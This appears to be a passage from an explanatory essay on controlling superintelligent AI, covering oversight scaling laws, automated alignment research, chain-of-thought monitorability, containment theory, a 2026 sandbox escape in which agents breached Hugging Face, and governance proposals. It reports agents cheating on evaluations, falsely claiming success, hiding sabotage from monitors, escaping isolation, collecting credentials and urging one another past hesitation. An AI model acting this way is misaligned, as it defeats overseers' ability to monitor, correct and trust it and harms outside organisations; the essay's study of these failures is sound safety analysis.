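People might not need to judge every answer if a strong model could learn what they mean from imperfect examples. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea, called *weak-to-strong generalisation*. They trained a small model on a task, used its answers, mistakes included, to train a much larger one, and measured how much the larger model improved on its teacher:

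share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered two-thirds of the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that a model at about the level of GPT-4 recovered a substantial part of the gap when its teacher was only as capable as GPT-2. The larger model probably already had much of the relevant knowledge, and the flawed examples were enough to show it which task to perform.

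More examples from the weak teacher do not always help. The same 2026 paper cites large experiments in which the student lost its advantage after enough of them. The teacher's errors can also do more damage in unfamiliar situations, according to *Trust Functions* (2026).

Learning from a weak teacher sometimes does little damage. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested models that predict people's preferences on kinds of preference absent from their training. With the simplest method, models that learned from a weak teacher scored 1.15 percentage points lower than models that learned from correct labels, and a new method narrowed the gap to 0.23 points. Much of the remaining error came from the unfamiliar preferences and would have occurred even with a perfect teacher.

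These experiments may make the method look better than it is, because researchers could compare each answer with a known correct one. Nobody will have such answers for problems that only a superintelligence can solve. Burns and his colleagues also warned that future models might imitate human errors more easily than a strong student imitates a small model's errors. A student that has learned to predict what its human teachers will approve of may look well aligned even when it repeats their mistakes.

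### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

The fullest attempt to measure how oversight changes with the gap in ability is by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had AI models play games in which a *Guard* tries to stop a usually more capable *Houdini* from escaping its oversight. Every model received an Elo rating in each role, as chess players do. The chance that the Guard wins is:

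p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

H and G are the two ratings in that game. The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal, and one game in 11 when its rating is 400 points lower. Engels and Baek's team then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

They also studied *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. The table gives the estimated chance of success with the best number of steps when the final system is 400 points above the first trusted model in general ability.

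| Game | What the Houdini has to do | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid detection by five villagers while eliminating them one by one | 13.5% |
| Debate | Convince a judge of the wrong answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Hide a flaw in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company in a story that another model narrates | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In all four games, success generally fell further as the gap grew.

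The trends in the individual games are more hopeful. In Mafia, debate and the wargames, greater general ability helped Guards more than Houdinis. It helped Houdinis more only in the coding game, where the more capable ones succeeded because more of their hidden flaws worked, not because they hid them better. Developers could therefore look for forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the checker more than the attacker.

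The percentages are not forecasts for real systems, because the models were much weaker than those of 2026, they deceived only because they were instructed to, and Engels and colleagues calculated the results for chains from single-step games. Still, the estimates are far too low for a technology that could escape human control.

### AI that does alignment research

AI could also help invent better alignment methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, two of whom worked with Anthropic, built teams of five agents from its model Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each team one fault to reduce in a small model. The ten faults included deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

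Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tested it in about 30 minutes on one chip. It then saw its scores on several standard tests and kept trying for up to 48 hours. The researchers kept one other test secret and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the best method improved the score on the secret test, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

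Twenty-eight human researchers each took one of seven of these faults and had up to eight hours to propose a method for it. The agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct contest. They suggest that people should choose the tests and refine the methods the agents find.

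In a test closer to what superintelligence would require, they also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on aligning an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment test covering the ten faults. The version Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are two points apart on Epoch's index of capabilities, or about seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year. This is good evidence that a model can improve the behavior of one slightly more capable than itself, if people already know which faults to look for.

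The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Mostly they resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by luck, but some tried to mislead the program that checked their plans. None of these attempts produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported, but they warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might succeed.

Serious faults that nobody has thought to test for are a harder problem. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AIs doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone. Agents learn to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be those people are least likely to notice. Current models already misreport their work sometimes. On impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time.

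Studies can also share the same error. Suppose ten studies find a new system safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be about one in ten million. But if they all depend on one theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, they have the same 10% chance of failing together. Copies of one AI doing the research are especially likely to share such assumptions. In most sciences, later experiments would reveal the mistake, but after the release of a dangerous superintelligence, it could be too late to correct it.

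### When a model's reasoning becomes harder to read

Developers can check some of what a model is doing by reading its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Other AI models can scan this text for signs of deception, so people don't have to read all of it.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and acknowledged that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes hid sabotage from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI's longer technical account, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*,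 calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged it for serious misconduct about half as often. OpenAI regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one, but the two are hard to assess separately because fewer flags could mean that a model misbehaves less or that it hides misconduct better. OpenAI found signs of evasion mainly when it asked the model to evade, which makes it more likely that Astra misbehaves less. However, OpenAI's confidence now depends more on methods other than reading the model's reasoning.

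Later models could make this problem worse. Astra reportedly uses a *looped* design, which passes information through the same parts of the network several times before producing each piece of text. This lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo called for an industry-wide standard to keep models' reasoning readable.

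### Who checks the checker?

The *regress objection* to scalable oversight applies when people cannot judge the strongest system themselves and rely on a weaker AI to do it. They have to know that the weaker AI is honest and competent, and if they need another AI to establish that, they face the same problem with that AI.

Supporters reply that the chain starts with a system people can check for themselves, and that each later step needs to bridge only a small gap. Once people confirm that the first system is not secretly working against them, it helps them align and test a slightly stronger one, which helps with the next. Claude Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 was a step of this size.

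Smaller steps make each check easier, but they also mean more checks, and one failure can ruin the chain. The model that Engels and colleagues use shows when the exchange is worthwhile. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first trusted one, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill to either side. The result depends on whether the checker has an advantage over an equally capable opponent:

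| Number of steps | Success if the checker has an 800-point advantage | Success if the checker has no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 83% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 88% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 78% | Almost zero |

If checkers have a large advantage besides intelligence, a few small steps in capability are much safer than one big one. Without that advantage, even a checker as capable as its opponent would lose half the time, and each extra step only adds another chance to fail. Keeping the gaps small therefore overcomes the regress objection only if checkers have some such advantage.

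Checkers have several advantages over a stronger AI system. Checking can be easier than producing, as with mathematical proofs. Developers can also run the system thousands of times, keep some tests secret, examine its internal workings and retrain it if it fails. People might also discover that a check failed and go back a step, although the simple model treats a failed check as final. But a checker trained on the same data as the system may share its blind spots, and if the system's reasoning is unreadable, the checker loses one of its best advantages.

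Even a reliable chain of AI oversight has to keep working through each new generation of AI. Engels and colleagues define a control half-life as the time until the chance of having kept control falls to one half. If each generation carries a 10% risk of permanent failure and lasts six months, the half-life is about three years and four months. Cutting the risk to 1% would extend it to about 34 years.

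This approach is clearly faster than enhancing people, because parts of it already exist and the work on Opus 4.8 took days. But those quick experiments dealt with faults that show up in short tests. Chen and colleagues expect some harder faults to appear only when agents work for days, so each experiment would take longer and alignment may improve more slowly than capability. An intelligence explosion would leave less time for these tests and widen the gap between one system and the next. Companies could keep the gaps small by finishing each round of checks before building a more capable system, but they would fall behind any competitor that did not wait.

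## Can a system more intelligent than its makers be contained?

Developers who cannot confirm that a system has safe aims can still contain it by limiting what it can do. They might run it on computers with no internet connection, in a room that blocks radio signals, and let it communicate only through a text screen. Vinge thought a mind much faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out, and later writers have worried about the same weakness.

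### Boxes and oracles

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, list four ways of limiting a system that Bostrom discussed in his 2014 book:

- *Boxing* cuts the system's physical and information links to the world.
- *Incentives* make it depend on rewards that people control, although it may not trust them to pay.
- *Stunting* gives it slow hardware or poor data.
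- *Tripwires* shut it down if it shows signs of becoming too dangerous.

All four can make the system less useful. Chalmers suggested keeping advanced AI in a simulated world until people understood how it behaved. As Fox (2024) recounts in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Chalmers also saw that a system with no information about the real world cannot help with any real problem.

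One compromise is an *oracle*, which *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines as an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. The paper found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. People consult an oracle in order to act on its answers, so a useful oracle influences the world even if it is perfectly contained. If a government made a vaccine from an oracle's recipe, a trial could show within months whether the vaccine worked, but not whether it would cause harm ten years later.

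An oracle might also persuade its keepers to release it. In 2002 Yudkowsky tested this by playing a boxed AI in five text-only conversations with people who had agreed to keep him in. Fox reports that three of the five let him out. Yudkowsky never published the conversations and nothing real was at stake, so the experiment shows little more than that a human can change some determined people's minds.

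Roman Yampolskiy has suggested limiting an oracle to yes-or-no answers. This would leave it little room to persuade people, but a single answer could still decide whether a billion people receive a vaccine. An oracle is safest when people can check its answers without trusting it. They could do this with a boxed system that produced only formal proofs, but few important decisions can be expressed as proofs.

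### The halting problem

Alfonseca and his co-authors argue that perfect containment is mathematically impossible. Their argument starts from the *halting problem*, the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

It is sometimes easy to tell whether a program will stop. A program that only prints one word will stop, and a program that repeats the same line forever will not. Other cases are very hard. One example is a program that tests the even numbers above 2 in turn and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It runs forever if every such number is the sum of two primes, which mathematicians have suspected since 1742 but never proved.

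Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If such a procedure, Halt, existed, a programmer could use it to write a program called Contrary. Contrary reads the text of any program and uses Halt to predict whether that program stops when its input is its own text. If the prediction is "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if it is "runs forever", Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what Halt predicts, so Halt is wrong about at least one program.

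Alfonseca and colleagues use this result to rule out a perfect test for harm:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then carries out a harmful act.
3. The new program harms people if T stops. If T runs forever, the program never reaches the harmful act.
4. A perfect test for harm, applied to the new program, would therefore reveal whether T stops.
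5. No procedure can do that for every T and I, so no perfect test for harm exists.

The proof covers all possible programs. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to superintelligence by assuming that such a system could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. A containment procedure that blocks the system whenever it would do harm, and otherwise lets it act, would then have to solve the halting problem.

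Iyad Rahwan, one of the co-authors, argues in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that the containment procedure is "unusable" because, if it has been running for a long time, nobody can tell whether it is still analysing the threat or has already stopped the AI.

### What the proof leaves possible

The proof is correct, but it rules out much less than the paper's title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers associated with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that developers need to judge only the program they are about to run, not every possible program. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

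In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does exactly what its specification requires. The proof took about 200,000 lines, for a program of about 8,700. A leading AI model contains at least billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so proofs about the software around the model are much more realistic than proofs about the model itself.

A developer can also refuse to run any program that has not been proven safe. For example, a checker might have one hour to examine each program, and the developer would reject any program it had not proven safe by then. If the checker's proofs are sound, the developer will reject some harmless programs but never approve a harmful one. The time limit also deals with Rahwan's concern, because the developer rejects any program whose check never finishes. But nobody can yet prove a claim as broad as "this system will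 harm no one" about a large AI model, so a strict rule would amount to a ban on such models.

Physical limits avoid the problem in another way, since a machine with no means of launching a missile cannot launch one, whatever program it runs. The developer has to know what the machine can access but does not have to predict everything its program will compute.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept part of this. In the 2016 version of their paper, they described containment as impossible in principle, but in the 2021 version they say this only of "total containment" and add that approximate methods could bring the error rate as low as anyone likes, though never to zero. They note that people run billions of programs without proof of safety and are right to feel confident about them. They doubt that this confidence should extend to superintelligence, and argue that systems that could be proved safe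 would be too restricted to help with epidemics or poverty.

CSER replies that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. This is true in principle, but companies are instead building coding agents, which are valuable because they can write and run almost any program. CSER also concedes that a system can be predictable in theory but too complex for anyone to predict in practice.

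Alfonseca and colleagues gave the example of the *busy beaver*, a very simple program that does as much as possible before it stops, given a fixed number of internal states. They wrote that about 40 programs with five states still could not be analyzed. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues settled the five-state case in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) by deciding whether each of 181,385,789 programs stops, and a computer checked the proof. Of the programs that stop, the longest-running takes 47,176,870 steps. People can therefore solve particular cases of a problem that has no general solution. But this case needed a large collaboration and gave the first new busy beaver value in more than 40 years, and AI systems are far larger than five-state programs.

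Real computers have limited memory, so in theory someone could decide whether a program halts by following it through every possible state of the machine. But a memory of only 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds that even if developers used only finite machines that always halt, no procedure could verify a claim about all such machines at once. CSER's answer applies here too, because a developer only has to verify one machine.

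Fox disputes a different part of the argument, Alfonseca and colleagues' additional use of Rice's theorem. The theorem establishes that no procedure can decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about what the program computes. Fox replies that containment depends on how a program works as well as on its output. Two programs may give the same harmless answer even though one of them writes a secret to memory where an observer could read it. Rice's theorem does not cover such differences, so Fox thinks containment has not been proven undecidable, though he suspects it is. His objection is weaker against the proof set out above, which does not use Rice's theorem.

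An effective response requires people to be able to correct or stop a system, which is a lower standard than complete control. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. Haider calls complete control unattainable, defining it as being able to predict everything an AI does and having it meet every safety requirement. Zookeepers can keep a tiger in a cage without having that kind of control over it.

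### The escapes of 2026

The practical record is more worrying than the theorem. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped the isolated environments in which the company was testing their hacking skills, although it had tested the isolation beforehand. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The incident left METR with over 70,000 messages and files to examine. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model.

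| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent gains internet access that OpenAI did not intend |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team begins repairs, which also erase the agents' messages |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
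| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents and then to the link with Hugging Face |

The alert came 54 days after the first unintended internet access. One OpenAI team had noticed the messages and the access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

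The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. The program did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

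The incident is better evidence for Hinton's view of subgoals than the chatbot test he cited. Without being told to, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. They did not need a humanlike wish to dominate to do so. But OpenAI found that a training run used to produce the model had rewarded similar probing, so the behaviour may come as much from that training as from any general tendency of intelligent systems. Other agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

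On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached the real systems of three outside organisations during tests dating back to April. The breaches did not require extraordinary intelligence, because people had misconfigured the tests.

OpenAI responded by pausing some training, isolating its test environments more strictly and limiting their internet access. It now requires automatic monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

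These measures address real gaps. OpenAI was not running the monitors it already used elsewhere on the tests, and it says its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. OpenAI produced both figures itself, with the benefit of hindsight. Fortune reports that the company asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to review only the events of 7 to 13 July, so outsiders have examined only part of what happened.

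Thirty minutes may also be too long. One agent hesitated over an action it thought was unauthorised. A second agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. Wiener warned that people may understand a fast machine only after it has finished, and this case fits his warning almost exactly.

CBS News quotes Kokotajlo as saying that AI companies "can't even align or control their AIs today". The incidents support him on the companies' practice in mid-2026, but they do not show whether anyone could contain a superintelligence. Much of what went wrong was ordinary carelessness, which a better-run company could avoid. But these agents were far from superintelligent and left plain accounts of what they were doing. A more capable system might find weaknesses that no human tester would, and give no sign that it had found them.

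### Why containment at best buys time

Even perfect containment protects people only from the systems inside it. If one company keeps a dangerous system contained for two years, but a rival builds an equally capable one after six months and connects it to the internet, the first company has delayed the danger by only six months. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without containing it.

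Companies also have strong reasons to loosen the containment of their own systems. A contained assistant can draft a contract but cannot send it, and can suggest a repair to a website but cannot make it. If an agent can produce 500 changes a day and a person can check and apply only 50, nine-tenths of its work goes unused. A competitor that lets its agents act directly can use all of their work. Each new connection to the outside may look reasonable by itself, but together they remove most of the barrier.

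In the timing test, containment therefore adds to T, the time until humans could lose control, but only until the least careful developer with a comparable system connects it to the outside world. That time is more valuable if researchers use it to examine the system's internal workings, or to get answers from it that they can check for themselves. Watching the boxed system behave well would not be enough, because of the treacherous turn that Bostrom described.

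## Can institutions govern or slow a process that outpaces them?

Containing one company's systems does little good if its rivals don't contain theirs, so some rules have to apply to every developer. The institutions that make such rules are slow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. In the meantime, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lawmakers had to add rules for a kind of AI that the first draft hardly covered.

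Institutions have two advantages over an individual trying to outthink a superintelligence. They can act before it exists, while people still approve every training run. They can also control the chips, electricity, data centres and skilled staff needed to train a leading model. An official can count chips or order a utility to cut off the power without understanding how the model works.

### How stock exchanges stop machines that trade too fast

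Financial regulators already oversee machines that act much faster than they can. Trading programs place orders within millionths of a second, while regulators need months to reconstruct an afternoon of market turmoil. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 20 minutes.

Prices were already falling on May 6, 2010, when one firm used a program to sell E-minis, contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to the official report, excerpted in Mother Jones (2010), the program had sold about 35,000 contracts worth $1.9 billion by 2:45 p.m. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US market regulator, reports in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010) that the Dow Jones index lost 573 points in five minutes and regained 543 in about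 a minute and a half. She also reports that one stock that had opened above $40 traded for a penny.

At 2:45:28 p.m., software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers returned, and futures prices stabilised when trading resumed. The Dow reached its lowest point within about two minutes. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause led to the recovery. It has an interest in saying so, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, though it warned that five seconds might be too short next time.

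The rule that regulators had written for a crash of the whole stock market did nothing. According to an SEC notice, the first threshold of this *circuit breaker* was then a 10% fall, and the Dow's fall stopped at 9.16%. Exchanges later cancelled the most distorted trades, in 326 securities. Within two weeks they proposed a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share whose price moved more than 10% in five minutes. In 2013 they also lowered the thresholds for the whole market:

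| Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | All US stock exchanges halt for 15 minutes |
| 13% | They halt for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | They close for the day |

The first two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the market crossed the 7% threshold four times:

| Date | Time of halt | Market's fall by the close |
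|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market without causing harm. The group's members came from exchanges and trading firms, so it was partly judging its own work. An academic study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, also found that the halts helped on balance. Prices swung more just after trading resumed, but people bought more of the hardest-hit shares. Still, on three of the four days the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt, because the news was bad and a pause only gave people time to absorb it.

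### What carries over to AI

Stock market circuit breakers work even though no regulator understands every trading program. People choose the threshold in advance and a computer applies it, so nobody has to decide in the middle of a crisis. AI regulators could copy this approach, and they could also copy the exchanges' practice of testing the market-wide halt four times a year. No government has publicly rehearsed an industry-wide stop to AI training.

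A halt also has to cover everyone. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in falling shares while other exchanges carried on automatically. Schapiro reported that some people thought the slower trading had attracted buyers, while others thought it had only sent orders elsewhere. An AI company that pauses alone similarly risks losing customers and staff to a rival.

Other features of the markets have no equivalent in AI. A share index is a public number that changes every second, but no comparable measure exists for dangerous AI abilities, and a model can deliberately do badly on a test. Exchanges could cancel bad trades, whereas no one can recall a model that thieves have copied or a developer has published. American exchanges all operate under one country's laws, while AI developers work in rival countries. Trading programs do not try to prevent a halt, but a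 capable AI with conflicting aims might. Finally, regulators set the 2010 threshold too high and got a second chance, which they would not get after a permanent loss of control over AI.

### How inspectors could verify a slowdown

Countries that agree to slow AI will want proof that the others are complying. Computing hardware is the easiest thing to check, because the computation that goes into training a model is:

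training computation = chips × speed of each chip × share of the speed in use × time

A hundred thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of full speed for 100 days, carry out about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Someone secretly using only a thousand of these chips would need 27 years to do the same work. Large training runs therefore need large sites, and inspectors could look for them in three steps.

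1. *Count the chips.* One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the leading AI chips. A register could start at their factories.
2. *Find them.* Satellites and electricity records reveal big data centres. A chip can also show roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a trusted computer. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within four milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away.
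3. *Check what they do.* In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional copies of the model they are training, so that inspectors could repeat part of the work and compare the results. If one chip in a hundred is doing forbidden work, a random check of 300 chips would miss all of them only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

The first two steps mostly rely on existing methods. The third requires secure features that most chips in use lack, and governments would have to let foreign inspectors near their most valuable computers. Smugglers have moved restricted chips across borders, so a register would have gaps from the start.

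A working paper from October 2026 proposes changing the chips, which would avoid much of the third step. Two of its more than two dozen co-authors, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Manufacturers would stop making training chips and instead make *inference-only* chips, which can run existing models efficiently but not train new ones. Holliday says manufacturers could also make the chips run only approved models. This would "hardwire" a pause of about ten years. People could keep using existing AI, which makes the plan less disruptive than closing data centres. But the training chips already in use would keep working for years, so inspectors would still have to monitor or retire them.

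### Halt, deter or pace

In 2025, Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt to progress towards superintelligence. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. Smaller groups pose little threat by themselves, because even 16 H100s running at 40% of full speed would need about five years to reach the training limit. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training. Its supporters want the halt to last until people can build superintelligence safely, perhaps with help from augmented researchers.

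In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence between states. They expect that any country close to dominating the world through AI would face sabotage by its rivals, from hidden cyberattacks on a training run to missile strikes on data centres. Knowing this, each country would hold back. They call this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

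An important weakness of the nuclear comparison is that a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and in private, with no clear line between an ordinary model and a bid for dominance. A rival could therefore strike too late, or start a war over a harmless project. Deterrence also does nothing about a system that escapes from a company no rival was watching. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that people might lose control of AI that improves itself. Fithian, quoted in Common Dreams, complained that Wang did not say Meta would slow down.

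Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to slow development without halting it, and a 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for the same approach. Amodei made the case in a September essay and proposed five principles for American law on 30 November. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before each training run and each release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and a regulator could ban the most dangerous ones. Independent assessors would work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

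Amodei's most original proposal is to limit how quickly AI can help build its successors. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic already keeps each new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

A fixed wait matters most when progress is fastest. In the explosive case described earlier, an unlimited number of doublings fit into 48 months. Adding a three-month wait to each doubling reduces that number to four. The real effect would be smaller, because the rule would stop only the newest model, and people and older models could continue the research during the wait.

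OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's, calling for flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such a limit would require a way to measure that gap, and none exists yet.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who enforces it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty halt (MIRI) | All large training runs | Governments, through inspections and sanctions | The United States and China have to agree |
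| Deterrence (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | Bids for dominance | Rival states, through sabotage | No clear line, and a risk of war |
| Pacing (Amodei) | How soon a new model helps to build the next | A national regulator | Foreign rivals need not follow |

A treaty halt would gain the most time but is the hardest to arrange. Pacing could start in one country, and its inspectors and reporting rules would be useful if governments later decided to halt.

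### Objections and replies

*Rivals will not stop.* Amodei estimates that American companies are a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China ignored an American slowdown, the slowdown would therefore gain a year at most before Chinese companies posed the same danger. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks an AI slowdown could be harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties.

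Whether rivalry rules out an agreement depends on how much each side thinks it would gain by racing ahead alone. Suppose a country assigns a value of 10 to both sides slowing down, 6 to racing ahead alone, 3 to both sides racing and 0 to slowing down alone. If p is the chance that its rival complies, slowing down is worth 10p and racing is worth 6p + 3(1 − p). Slowing down is better whenever p is above about 43%, and inspections can raise p. But if the country values racing ahead alone at 12, it will race however good the inspections are. An agreement therefore requires leaders to believe that a superintelligence might escape even its own builders' control.

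Limits on chips can delay rapid growth in machine intelligence by years but not decades, unless governments keep lowering the threshold at which the limits apply or restrict research as well, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language ability halves about every eight months. At that pace, it would fall by a factor of about 33,000 in ten years, and a training run that now fills a huge data centre might fit in an office. A halt would slow this trend, because researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work. At a quarter of the pace, the factor over ten years would be only about 13.

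*Controls would concentrate power.* The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office", according to Freedom Bunker. He argues that the plan relies on regulators whom nobody has aligned, and that rules only large companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. This is a serious objection to a licensing agency that answers to one president or works closely with the firms it licenses. Courts, legislatures and foreign inspectors could share the power to halt development, though decisions would then be slower. An unrestricted race could also concentrate power, because the winner might hold more of it than any regulator.

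*Delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.* About 60 million people die each year, and supporters of rapid development expect AI to cure diseases. Suppose it could prevent half of these deaths. A one-year delay would then result in 30 million deaths. If the same delay cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save an expected 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today, so it would be worthwhile. The lives lost and saved would be equal if the risk fell by a little under 0.4 points. The delay is worthwhile only if it makes AI safer, so a pause during which nobody does safety research would lead to those deaths without any benefit.

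### What the companies have done

For several years the main limits on AI development were those that companies set for themselves. Anthropic had pledged to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had hacking abilities at the "critical" level. OpenAI's own framework called for halting development at that level, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026). Bilge writes for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. OpenAI paused some training while it improved its security. In early September it classified Astra as critical and released it with restrictions on those abilities.

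After the summer's escapes, both companies stopped more of their own work than any AI developer had before:

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Training in its riskier environments | Several weeks |
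| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | No end date when OpenAI announced it |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better |

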